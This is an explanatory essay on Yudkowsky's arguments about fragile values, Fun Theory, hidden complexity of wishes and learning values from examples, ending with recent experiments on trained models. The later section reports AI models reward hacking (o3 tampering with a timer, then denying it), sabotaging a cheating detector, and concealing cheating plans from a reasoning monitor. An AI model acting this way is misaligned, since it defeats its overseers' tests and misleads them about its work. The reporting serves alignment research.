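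This is a good reply to the claim that any error in an AI's values is fatal, but it leaves hard problems unsolved. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to take over without lying. Its objection to seizing power might also be too weak when the reward is large, or it might behave well only until it saw a chance to succeed. Carlsmith thought limiting what an AI can do would help with the first two problems. He still considered it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human minds to refuse power.

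Yudkowsky now puts less weight on fragility. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, makes little use of the old argument because current methods are unlikely to produce "that kind of close miss". He expects AI systems to acquire goals that roughly fit their training but lead to quite different outcomes once the systems have more options. Researchers can study this problem, called inner alignment, by training AI systems and observing what they do in unfamiliar situations.

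## Essays on what a good far future would contain

In the six weeks before he posted *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky wrote a series about what a good future would contain, a subject he called Fun Theory. The question was what would be left worth doing if technology removed disease, poverty and drudgery. The Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences* lists 26 essays in the series, the first from 17 December 2008. In late January, he condensed them into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for authors who want to imagine a world where people might like to live.

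Yudkowsky explained in *The Uses of Fun (Theory)* (2009) that the series has two purposes in the argument about AI. One is to answer the charge that any safe future would be dull. He quoted the novelist Susan Ertz's remark that millions long for immortality but do not know what to do on a rainy Sunday afternoon. He thought that people who cannot imagine enjoying the future will not work for it.

The essays also illustrate how many things people value. Yudkowsky wrote that when people picture a future without humans, they take away a few obviously human details, such as liking peanut butter. They still imagine minds that enjoy art, get bored with repetition and feel happy when they finish a task, but a paperclip maximizer would care about none of these things.

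### Challenge, novelty and growth

*High Challenge* (2008) starts from the prophecy that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. Games also take effort, so the essay imagines programmers writing software to help players past the hard parts, then making the games easier, until people sit and stare at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concludes that people should want to replace low-quality work with high-quality work rather than get rid of work altogether.

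He made an exception for goals where only the result matters. If a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offers one for thirty dollars, the researcher should buy it, because one patient's suffering outweighs the fun of solving the problem. But curing cancer cannot give life a lasting purpose, because the work ends when someone succeeds.

A hard task also becomes dull if it never changes. In "Complex Novelty", Yudkowsky proposed that an activity is new only if it teaches something new. His example in "In Praise of Boredom" is a level of Super Mario Brothers, which is not a new experience when the pixels change colour slightly. More intelligent people would exhaust a game sooner, but they could also take on challenges they could not have understood before. He therefore wanted people to become more intelligent over time, slowly enough to get used to each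 change.

One reader brought up Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who gives himself a new passion from time to time, such as making table legs on a lathe. Someone who can edit his own mind never has to be bored, even by a task that teaches him nothing. Yudkowsky generally advised improving people's surroundings before altering their minds, which he considered much harder and ethically riskier. The difficulty and risk are good reasons to be careful, but they do not show that anything is wrong with Peer's life.

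Yudkowsky also wanted each person's life to keep getting better. A heaven with streets of gold and no work sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but might not be much fun two months later. He added that people should look forward to improvements without knowing exactly what they will be, so that each one is a pleasant surprise.

His next proposal was that people should live by their own strength. Hunter-gatherers made their own bows, baskets and flutes, hunted for themselves and played their own music. Fictional utopias tend to give people increasingly powerful buttons that they understand less and less. Yudkowsky preferred a future where people use their own brains and bodies, or tools they know how to build.

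The LessWrong writer Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, asked what would happen if she wanted to play the flute now, but whittling one was her planned activity for century seventeen. She did not want to eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah while she worked out how to fire pottery. She pointed out that people have always relied on one another's skills, and that even in prehistory they carried things in baskets someone else had woven. She also saw no need for constant improvement if life was already wonderful.

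### Real people and convincing imitations

In "Interpersonal Entanglement", Yudkowsky argued against giving everyone an artificially perfect partner. Other people are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, so he thought needing them less would make life simpler and poorer. He also thought it reasonable to care whether the person he loved was real or a chatbot without feelings, even if he could never tell the difference.

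The philosopher Robert Nozick had made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience. Someone could float in a tank for life while believing they were making friends or writing a great novel. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse, because they want to do these things as well as feel that they are doing them.

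In the comments under Alicorn's post, one reader disagreed, saying they would have signed up for such a machine without much hesitation if it worked as advertised. Another asked whether Abraham Lincoln should have entered one and freed the slaves there, without a war. The Lincoln example shows why someone with duties to others should stay out, but this reason would weaken in a future where nobody needed rescuing. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to suppose that they had been living in the machine all along, nearly half chose to stay. People's usual reluctance to enter may therefore come partly from attachment to the life they already have.

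Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" describes a future that grants most of what people say they want. A man named Stephen wakes up on Mars with his old injuries healed, in the company of the most beautiful woman he has ever met. She is the ideal companion an AI made for him after it moved the men to Mars and the women to Venus, and everyone else has been given one too. Stephen's wife and daughter are healthy and will have long, happy lives, but he will not see them again for a long time.

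The AI's maker told it to maximize people's happiness, subject to 107 exclusions, none of which ruled out separating families. The AI knows that people would not have chosen this, but its maker did not program it to care. Stephen has youth, health, safety and the prospect of love, but he has lost the people he loved and any say in the matter.

Readers disagreed about the story. In the comments under a later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Failed Utopia #4-2*, one called its premise sexist, while another defended it as an example of what could happen if developers got a Friendly AI almost right. Some readers rather liked the world the story described, and one wrote elsewhere that it was better than having everyone he cared about suffer and die. He had a point, but a future can be better than the present and still fall far short of what the same technology could have provided.

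### Help from greater minds

Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence could spoil people's lives by doing everything for them. He compared it to parents who leave a child a hundred million dollars. The child could still achieve something, but might have little reason to try.

In *Free to Optimize*, an AI wants someone to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that the person will earn $999,750 and hands over the other $250. The person seems to have earned 99.975% of the money. But if the AI had foreseen earnings of only x dollars, it would have given 1,000,000 − x, and the total would have been

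x + (1,000,000 − x) = 1,000,000.

The person's effort doesn't change the result. If a second AI gives everyone $1,000,000 and leaves them alone, the same person ends up with $1,999,750, and every dollar they earn adds to their total. Yudkowsky concluded that the second AI helps more but interferes less.

This assumes that the first AI's predictions are accurate. Someone who took the $250 and then did nothing would have only $250, but a good enough predictor would have predicted that. Yudkowsky admitted that his view makes an awkward demand on a Friendly AI, because people would care how it reached a decision as well as what it did. A reader suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less.

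Yudkowsky's tentative solution was a world with better rules and no meddling gods. Gravity makes no exceptions, so people study it and learn to fly instead of praying for it to spare their aeroplane. Better rules might let a careless cook get a painful blister but not a crippling injury. A reader doubted that such rules could be simple. To prevent only the crippling injuries, something would have to recognize them, and that might require an intelligence watching over everyone after all.

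*Amputation of Destiny* (2008) applies these ideas to the Culture, the civilization in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its citizens are healthy and good-looking, can produce pleasant drugs in their own glands, and usually live for about four hundred years before choosing to die. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the larger ships and habitats. Yudkowsky complained that the citizens face few real challenges and never seem to grow wiser, but he objected most to the Minds, because people need to be needed and the Minds do not need them. He compared the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four children are "just along for the ride".

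Banks had already written in *A few notes on The Culture* that people hate to feel exploited, but "they also hate to feel useless". His citizens find a purpose in the Culture's good works for less fortunate civilizations. Yudkowsky replied that the Minds could do this work better and faster, and that the work would end when there was nobody left to help. One reader defended the Minds, arguing that humans left to themselves would eventually let some power-hungry group wreck everything.

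Banks also thought an AI would regard a machine that filled the universe with copies of itself as mad and boring. Yudkowsky regarded boredom as a human value that an AI might lack. They disagree less than they seem to, because Banks explains that the Culture designs its AIs to want experience and understanding, and Yudkowsky worried about AIs whose makers had not managed to do this.

### People inside an AI's predictions

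Yudkowsky hoped that the first superintelligence would not be conscious, partly because creating a new kind of conscious being cannot be undone. *Nonperson Predicates* explained that even an AI that was not conscious might create conscious people by accident. An AI trying to predict someone's behaviour would look for the most accurate model of that person, which might be a simulation so detailed that it was a person too. The simulation would talk about its inner experience for much the same reasons as the original. An AI might try out trillions of such models and delete each one when its predictions failed, killing a person every time.

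He wanted a test that could prove a model harmless before the AI ran it. A nonperson predicate is a test with two possible results:

- 0 means that the model is definitely not a person.
- 1 means that it may or may not be a person.

The test can return 1 for any number of harmless models, but must never return 0 for a person. Developers could use several such tests, and a model would be safe to run if any of them returned 0. A test that always returned 1 would never make a dangerous mistake, but it would not let the AI run any models. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no useful test.

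A reader asked why the AI could not solve this problem itself. The answer was that the AI would have to work out what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious along the way. Arbital now calls the problem "mindcrime", a term it credits to Bostrom, and notes that some plans for safe AI would make the problem worse. For example, coherent extrapolated volition requires the AI to model people in detail.

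The danger depends on two uncertain claims. One is that a computer simulation can be conscious, which many philosophers doubt. The other is that accurate prediction requires a simulation detailed enough to be conscious. Novelists can often tell what their characters would do, presumably without creating anyone who suffers. But if both claims are true, an AI could do enormous harm without hurting anyone outside the computer, as *Mindcrime introduction* points out.

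### Bostrom's harder version of the question

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom returned to the subject of Fun Theory, asking what people would do if technology could solve every practical problem. Machines would make leisure as unnecessary as work, as Udell summarizes the premise in *David Udell's Shortform*. Someone who wanted to learn physics could have an AI put the knowledge straight into their head, so studying from a textbook would be needless suffering.

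Yudkowsky mostly avoids this problem by making such help unavailable, because he thought that even an unused shortcut makes a challenge feel less real. Alicorn objected that hiding the shortcut does not help, because if an AI knows the answer and will not tell her, her ignorance is "something of a fake problem". The philosopher Bernard Suits, who thought that people in utopia would spend their time playing games, pointed out that golfers could carry the ball to the hole but choose not to, because they want to play golf. People might solve the problem by giving up shortcuts in other parts of life too, though it is harder there to feel that much depends on the result.

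Bostrom also takes pleasure more seriously as a fallback. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, people who found nothing else to do would at worst have perfect bliss forever, perhaps with experiences as rich as a walk in the woods at sunrise. This would not have reassured Yudkowsky, who wrote in *High Challenge* that he did not want to become "a happy blob" and that he valued real effort and real success as well as the experience of them, though people who care only about how life feels have no reason to share his objection.

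### Whose idea of fun?

An imagined future is evidence about the preferences of its author and of the readers who like or dislike it. It can also count against a proposed goal, because readers who are appalled by a world that achieves the goal perfectly must want something the goal leaves out. But imagined futures cannot show what an AI will do, whether the world described is possible, or whether people would still enjoy it after a hundred years.

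Readers can dislike the description of a future that would be good. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky argued that descriptions of utopia naturally sound dull, uniform and alien, because stories need conflict and it is hard to describe billions of people who all live differently. Yudkowsky claimed in *Eutopia is Scary* that a truly better future would shock people from the present. He thought Benjamin Franklin would be horrified by some of the ways the modern world has improved. One reader asked how anyone could know that these changes were improvements and that Franklin would be wrong to be horrified.

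The most common objection to Fun Theory is that it describes one man's tastes. A commenter addressed by others as Robin, presumably Hanson, asked whether the essay on boredom was about the human idea of boring or just "the Eliezer concept of boring". He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly for the status. Another reader compared people who can play Mario Kart thousands of times with those who need each new Final Fantasy. Banks was more modest about his own utopia, the Culture. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) reports that when CNN asked whether he would like to live there, he called it his "secular heaven" but added that he had not surveyed anyone else. Opinion polls are better evidence of what most people want than any single author's essays. Karnofsky tried them to find out whether any utopia has broad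 appeal, though in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* he suspected that others found this "pretty goofy".

Alicorn worried that if an AI enforced such a list, anyone denied something they wanted would know that a person had decided this was for their own good. Vladimir Nesov gave the best reply in the comments under her post. He explained that developers should give an AI a way to work out what the rules ought to be, rather than program the laws into it, and that the series is itself an argument against writing such rules by hand. Its purpose is to train readers to notice what is missing from a proposed utopia.

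On this reading, disagreement about the list supports the claim that human values are complex, because differences between people add to what an AI would have to get right. The answer to the charge that such a future would be dull also holds, since people do not all have to enjoy the same future. But the objection undermines any suggestion that Yudkowsky had found laws of fun that apply to everyone.

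## Counterexamples to simple plans for friendly AI, and what language models show

If nobody should write the rules of a good future by hand, an AI's makers need another way to give it good goals. Between November 2007 and August 2008, Yudkowsky wrote four essays against the plans he heard most often, giving cases where each would go wrong. The plans were a single simple goal, a carefully worded wish, a machine that would understand what its programmers meant, and a machine that would learn goodness from examples.

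### One goal for everything

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky described people who told him they had found the one simple goal that would make a superintelligence safe. One such goal was to increase complexity. When he asked its proponents why a machine with this goal would care whether mothers loved their children, they answered that the parent-child bond is complex, so the machine would encourage it.

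Yudkowsky replied that a machine searching for complexity would keep looking for something more complex. In one standard technical sense, random noise is more complex than any family, because no program much shorter than the noise can reproduce it.

He also pointed out that someone who recommends complexity because it leads to motherly love must already value motherly love. A person who valued only complexity would have to say that love is good only because it adds complexity, and would persuade hardly anyone.

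A counterexample of this kind refutes a goal only for people who dislike the result, and refuting ten simple goals does not prove that an eleventh will fail. For the general claim that simple goals fail, Yudkowsky relied on his evolutionary argument that people have many separate desires.

### A wish stated in words

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky replaced the genie of folklore with an imaginary device that has no mind. The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen event happens. The user can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will almost always come up tails:

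P(tails) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 99%

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and cannot reach their elderly mother, who is inside a burning building. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so the user scans a photograph of the mother and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

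The pump has a button for users who regret their wish, and pressing it almost always causes a reset. The button doesn't protect the user, because a future where nobody can press it avoids a reset just as well as one where nobody wants to. In the example, a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it.

Forbidding explosions would not help much, since the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky listed other preferences that a human rescuer would take into account without thinking. The user wants her alive, unburned and not terrified, and would sacrifice the family dog to save her but would rather not. He concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

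The conclusion depends on how strongly the pump favours extreme outcomes. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters have a 9% chance of carrying the mother out alive and an explosion has a 0.1% chance of throwing her out. If the user asks only that she end up outside, the pump keeps those proportions, and the rescue is 90 times as likely as the explosion. But if a future in which she lands 200 metres away is 10,000 times as likely to survive the resets as one in which she stands 20 metres away, the explosion becomes about 110 times as likely as the rescue.

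A modest wish can be fairly safe when most of the ordinary ways to fulfil it are harmless. Even a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building needs more detail, because firefighters might carry out her body after the fire. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for wishes that reward extreme outcomes and for machines powerful enough to achieve them.

### Expecting the machine to understand

*Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) includes stories about beginners learning to program. One student's program for calculating a cookie recipe started with an instruction to preheat the oven. Another student's program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before calculating it. That student thought the computer should put the steps in the right order, since anyone could see what the right answer was.

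Yudkowsky thought people imagined a little person inside the machine who read the program and decided whether to follow it. Some expected this person to throw off any rule the programmers imposed. He answered, "The program is the AI." A decision to break a rule, or to be kind, has to come from the program and whatever it learns. IBM's Deep Blue found better chess moves than its makers could have, but it did so by running their code.

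Language models can now do roughly what both students expected. They can turn a recipe into a working program, and they usually move a misplaced total to the right place. This fits Yudkowsky's main point, because the models got these abilities from training. But he also wrote that AI's builders would have to understand how a skill such as chess works and construct it from scratch. Developers have since trained networks to do many things, though nobody can fully explain how the networks do them.

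### Learning goodness from examples

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also distrusted written rules. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) worried that a superintelligence would search any set of laws for loopholes, like a clever lawyer. He proposed giving machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them. He warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because a machine might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

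In the draft AI chapter he circulated in June 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a better judge of human expressions than any person, and that this judge would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

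Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an old version of his idea. By 2004, he had replaced fixed recognition of happiness with a machine that would keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He said he had picked Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal.

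Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer on 12 June. He agreed that "a superintelligence could discriminate between tiny molecular smiley faces and human smiles", but pointed out that any program can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, which is a different task from sorting new pictures the way a person intended. Suppose the training data consists of three smiles labelled as good examples and some dogs, cats and boats labelled as bad ones. A rule that counts smiley faces as smiles and a rule that excludes them both fit this data. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalizes, and he thought a bigger network of the same kind would learn the same rule.

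Three days later, Hibbard answered that people agree about most categories, which is how they understand one another. He said there is a very clear consensus, for example, that a tiny smiley face is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to sort things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject two years later in *Magical Categories*, arguing that people use their values to decide the boundaries of even simple-sounding categories such as "smile". Hibbard excluded smiley faces because he did not want an AI to make them, but someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling. Technology also creates cases that nobody thought about when labelling the examples. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether to switch off life support for Terri Schiavo,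 an American woman with severe brain damage, because the Greeks never faced that decision.

Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect smile detector would lead to disaster. A weak AI would seem to work well, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. A superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then copy them. Hibbard's revised plan would reward it for mass-producing things that resembled programmers saying yes. Both plans fail because they reward signs of happiness or approval, which a powerful machine can produce without the happiness or approval, even if it understands "smile" and "agreement" correctly.

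By 2012, the dispute had shifted. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard pointed out that linguists had spent generations writing rules for language, but computers did better when they learned from large amounts of real text. He expected the same of values. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, agreed that a superintelligence could learn human values but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard worried more about an AI that understood its rich and powerful owners perfectly and helped them dominate everyone else.

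Hibbard was right about how machines would learn. Models trained on human writing have picked up human categories well enough to distinguish a galaxy full of smiley faces from one full of happy people. Yudkowsky had the better argument about rewards, because a machine can identify what people mean and still pursue a poor substitute.

### The story of the tanks

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem of learning from examples with a story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks in a forest and 100 of forest without tanks. They trained a neural network on half of the pictures, and it sorted the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tested the network on other photographs, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny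 ones. Their own test didn't reveal this because weather and tanks matched in the same way in the pictures they had held back.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never found an original source for the tank story and that it might not be true. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that the story probably never happened. In some versions the network detects the time of day or how the film was developed, and in others it has to tell American tanks from Russian ones. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 version that already calls the story a legend.

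The story may have started as a question from the audience at a talk. The LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes an email from the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who said the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks, and had suggested that the network was only telling sunny pictures from cloudy ones. Branwen thinks the researchers had chosen their pictures in a way that avoided this problem.

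Similar mistakes do happen. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one system than at the others, so recognizing the system helped them predict pneumonia.

Developers can find mistakes like this by testing a system somewhere new, as the Pentagon does in the story. Branwen therefore recommends dropping the story and focusing on larger dangers, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Testing helps less if a machine misbehaves only once it is too powerful to correct.

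### The dispute over GPT-4

Three questions run together in these arguments:

- **Knowledge:** can an AI predict what people would approve of?
- **Specification:** can its makers get a statement of human values that they could use as its goal?
- **Motivation:** will the AI act on those values, even when it has the power to do something else?

In October 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, should make MIRI more optimistic. He accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to know what people value; his argument was about specifying those values. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually followed the intention behind an instruction instead of its literal wording. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary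 person's. People could read and use these answers, unlike knowledge hidden inside a machine that might lie.

Barnett could point to earlier statements from MIRI. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because no training data could fully convey a category such as "good". In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used as an example the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene a fairly realistic fictional picture of AI, and explained that the instruction left out other things Mickey cared about.

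Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting human values into its preferences, and the complexity of those values made this harder and more dangerous because so much had to go in correctly. He compared progress in prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need ball bearings but is impossible to build for other reasons.

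Soares also remembered that, in the old argument, people assumed an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Rob Bensinger said that MIRI's main concern had been how to aim a superintelligence at any chosen goal at all. He doubted that good language skills solved a major part of that problem, and asked for a concrete way they would help.

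Some of Yudkowsky's early writing supports him. In his 2006 email to Hibbard, he said that a superintelligence could tell smiles from smiley faces. In the comments under *Magical Categories* in 2008, he wrote that an unfriendly AI's models of human moral reasoning would be "highly empirically accurate", because it would use them to manipulate people.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay on wishes. He complained that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected AI to have trouble understanding human values, although its main example is not an AI. In a later comment, he explained that the essay is about how much information has to get into a machine's preferences. He used 13,333 bits as an illustration and thought that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would pose about the same problem. The essay leaves open whether people could supply the information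 by answering 13,333 yes-or-no questions.

Yudkowsky is right about knowledge, but Barnett is right that the essays also treated specification as a serious obstacle. The Outcome Pump's user fails because they cannot state what they want. *Magical Categories* tells readers to look beyond learning from labelled examples altogether. Language models have made specification much easier than either essay suggested.

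It is less clear whether a model's answers are good enough to serve as a superintelligence's goal. One participant in the debate suggested that a program could now ask GPT-4 what is good, so complicated values would no longer need a long description. Another replied that "phone a stranger and ask" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. A third objected that a stranger would be slower and less intelligent than the machine and could not follow its plans, while a language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge. This would help, but the machine would still have to respect the model's judgement instead of looking for bad plans that the model mistakenly approves.

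People also used "human values" in two senses. One is what most people say they value, which a language model can report. The other, which Yudkowsky often meant, is what people would value if they knew more and thought for longer, as in coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody can use a survey to check a model's answers about this second sense.

Another objection was that better knowledge makes wrong goals easier to describe as well as the right one. Solomonoff induction assigns higher initial probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. If a wrong goal does equally well in training and its description is 10 bits shorter, it starts out about 1,000 times as probable as the right goal. A better model of the world does not change these odds if it shortens both descriptions by the same amount. Nobody has measured these lengths for a real AI, so the objection does not show that an AI would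 learn the wrong goal.

Barnett and others replied that language models carry out instructions as well as understand them. Barnett asked Yudkowsky how capable AI would have to become before it stopped doing so. He asked, for example, whether it would count against Yudkowsky's theory if an AI matched the top 1% of people at long computer tasks, did what its users intended, and still let them shut it down. The question is good because answering it requires a prediction that experience could contradict.

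### Whether training gives models the intended values

Experiments on trained models mostly provide evidence about motivation. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it did not mention. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none.

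In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but the model did not become hostile. It seems to have learned from both the code and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. This makes it unsafe to assume that training on a narrow task will have only narrow effects.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got a stronger result later in 2025 by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice to try dangerous sports. Some of the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The researchers could train a model to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise only by penalizing changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without that penalty, training made the model behave badly in general, because that was a more efficient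 way to fit the examples.

This is the problem in Yudkowsky's email about smiles, since two rules fit the same data and the learner's own tendencies determine which one it learns. But the result is also encouraging, because it suggests that networks have something like a general category of bad behaviour, and training might move them away from it just as easily. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

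Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick the designers did not intend, is closer to Yudkowsky's story of the smile detector. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it tampered with the timer. After one case of cheating, METR asked o3 ten times whether it had done what the user wanted, and it said no every time. This was a failure of motivation, since o3 could tell what the user wanted and did something else.

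In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Asked to help write a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent.

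When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. As with the insecure code, the effect of the training depended on what the behaviour implied.

Rewards can also teach a model to hide what it does. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when a second model found that it had written about cheating in its reasoning. The model in training learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning and still cheated much of the time. This result is relevant to specification as well as motivation, because the researchers wanted the model not to cheat but penalized it for writing about cheating.

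The most hopeful evidence comes from attempts to teach good behaviour directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) tried several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Practice on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits. The results therefore depend heavily on the kind of training, and a good score can mean only that a model has learned to handle cases like those in the test.

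Safety training also failed to carry over in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, where it improved the model's behavior in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. For now, developers can only learn which kinds of training carry over by testing them on models that people can still correct. Yudkowsky's smile detector would have passed such tests, because it behaved badly only after it became too powerful to correct.

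## The author's account of his own error and the rules he drew from it

As a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and let it discover the right goals itself. He told this story in a series of autobiographical essays in the autumn of 2008, which the 2015 book groups under the title "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age". Around the same time, he wrote essays about moral rules people should never break and about attempting problems that look impossible. Many of his early writings survive online, so readers can check his memory against them.

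### The case for speed

*Raised in Technophilia* describes Yudkowsky's childhood among people who thought warnings about technology were usually wrong. In 2008 he still believed that history partly supported their view. According to figures he cited, slow drug approval in the United States prevented about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, but caused at least 20,000 by delaying good ones.

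His career began when he read in a library copy of Vernor Vinge's *True Names* that history would reach a "singularity" beyond which nobody could predict it. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) records his reaction: "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In November 1996, aged 17, he announced a web page in a message headed *Sites*. The page gave an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

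Two weeks later, Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list why he expected superintelligences to be ethical. Most goals serve some further goal, as when someone crosses a room for a tissue in order to stop an itch. He thought a mind able to question all its goals would look for one that justified itself, and that this goal would be the same for every mind. He added that if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

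*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs a more elaborate version from 1997. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome scores zero, so the advantage of building a superintelligence is

p × [U(build) − U(don't build)] + (1 − p) × [0 − 0].

He concluded that he could ignore the possibility that life is meaningless, because it had no bearing on what to do. If life does have a meaning, he reasoned, philosophers have failed to find it, so people need a smarter mind to find it. He thought that anyone who said this mind would kill everyone was claiming either that killing everyone was right or that nothing was right or wrong. If nothing was right or wrong, then building the mind could not be wrong.

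This argument rests on a confusion between "no goal would persuade every possible mind" and "nothing matters to anyone". People who want to live still want to even if the universe gives them no reason. Suppose that p, the chance that life has a meaning, is 50%, and that building the machine scores 100 if life has one. If it has none, the machine kills everyone, which people would score at −1,000. The younger Yudkowsky would have counted the second case as zero and got an expected score of 50. Counting what people want gives 50 − 500 = −450.

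A reader who had held the same view in the 1990s pointed out another gap. Before a machine can search for the true morality, its programmers have to specify what would count as finding it.

Yudkowsky wrote the reconstruction from memory because rereading his old work was too painful, but the old work largely confirms it. *Singularity Analysis* (1998) gives a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless and says that this "cancels out". It also shows that he knew more about the danger than he later remembered. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he said he had assumed that AI could not be dangerous, but in 1998 he wrote that if superintelligences needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead".

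He thought it very unlikely that a programming mistake could cause this. He gave an 85% chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, an AI's rational goals were certain to defeat any arbitrary goals its makers had given it.

### How the plan came apart

His first serious worry only gave him another reason for the plan. In 1997 or 1998, fellow enthusiasts argued that people could easily defend themselves against weapons made with nanotechnology, perhaps behind walls of diamond. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear bomb, and realised that humanity might not survive. He decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology did. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set a target of 2010 for an AI that could redesign itself, and said that 2005 would be better. *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) said humanity's role was to "become or create our successors".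 That December, Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew what the AIs would do, but thought building them was probably better than waiting for people to blow themselves up.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* dates Yudkowsky's next doubt to 2000, when he wondered whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather live. It seemed wrong to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored that preference. Yudkowsky began to design a fallback morality for the AI, and so had to think for the first time about how anyone could put a morality into a program.

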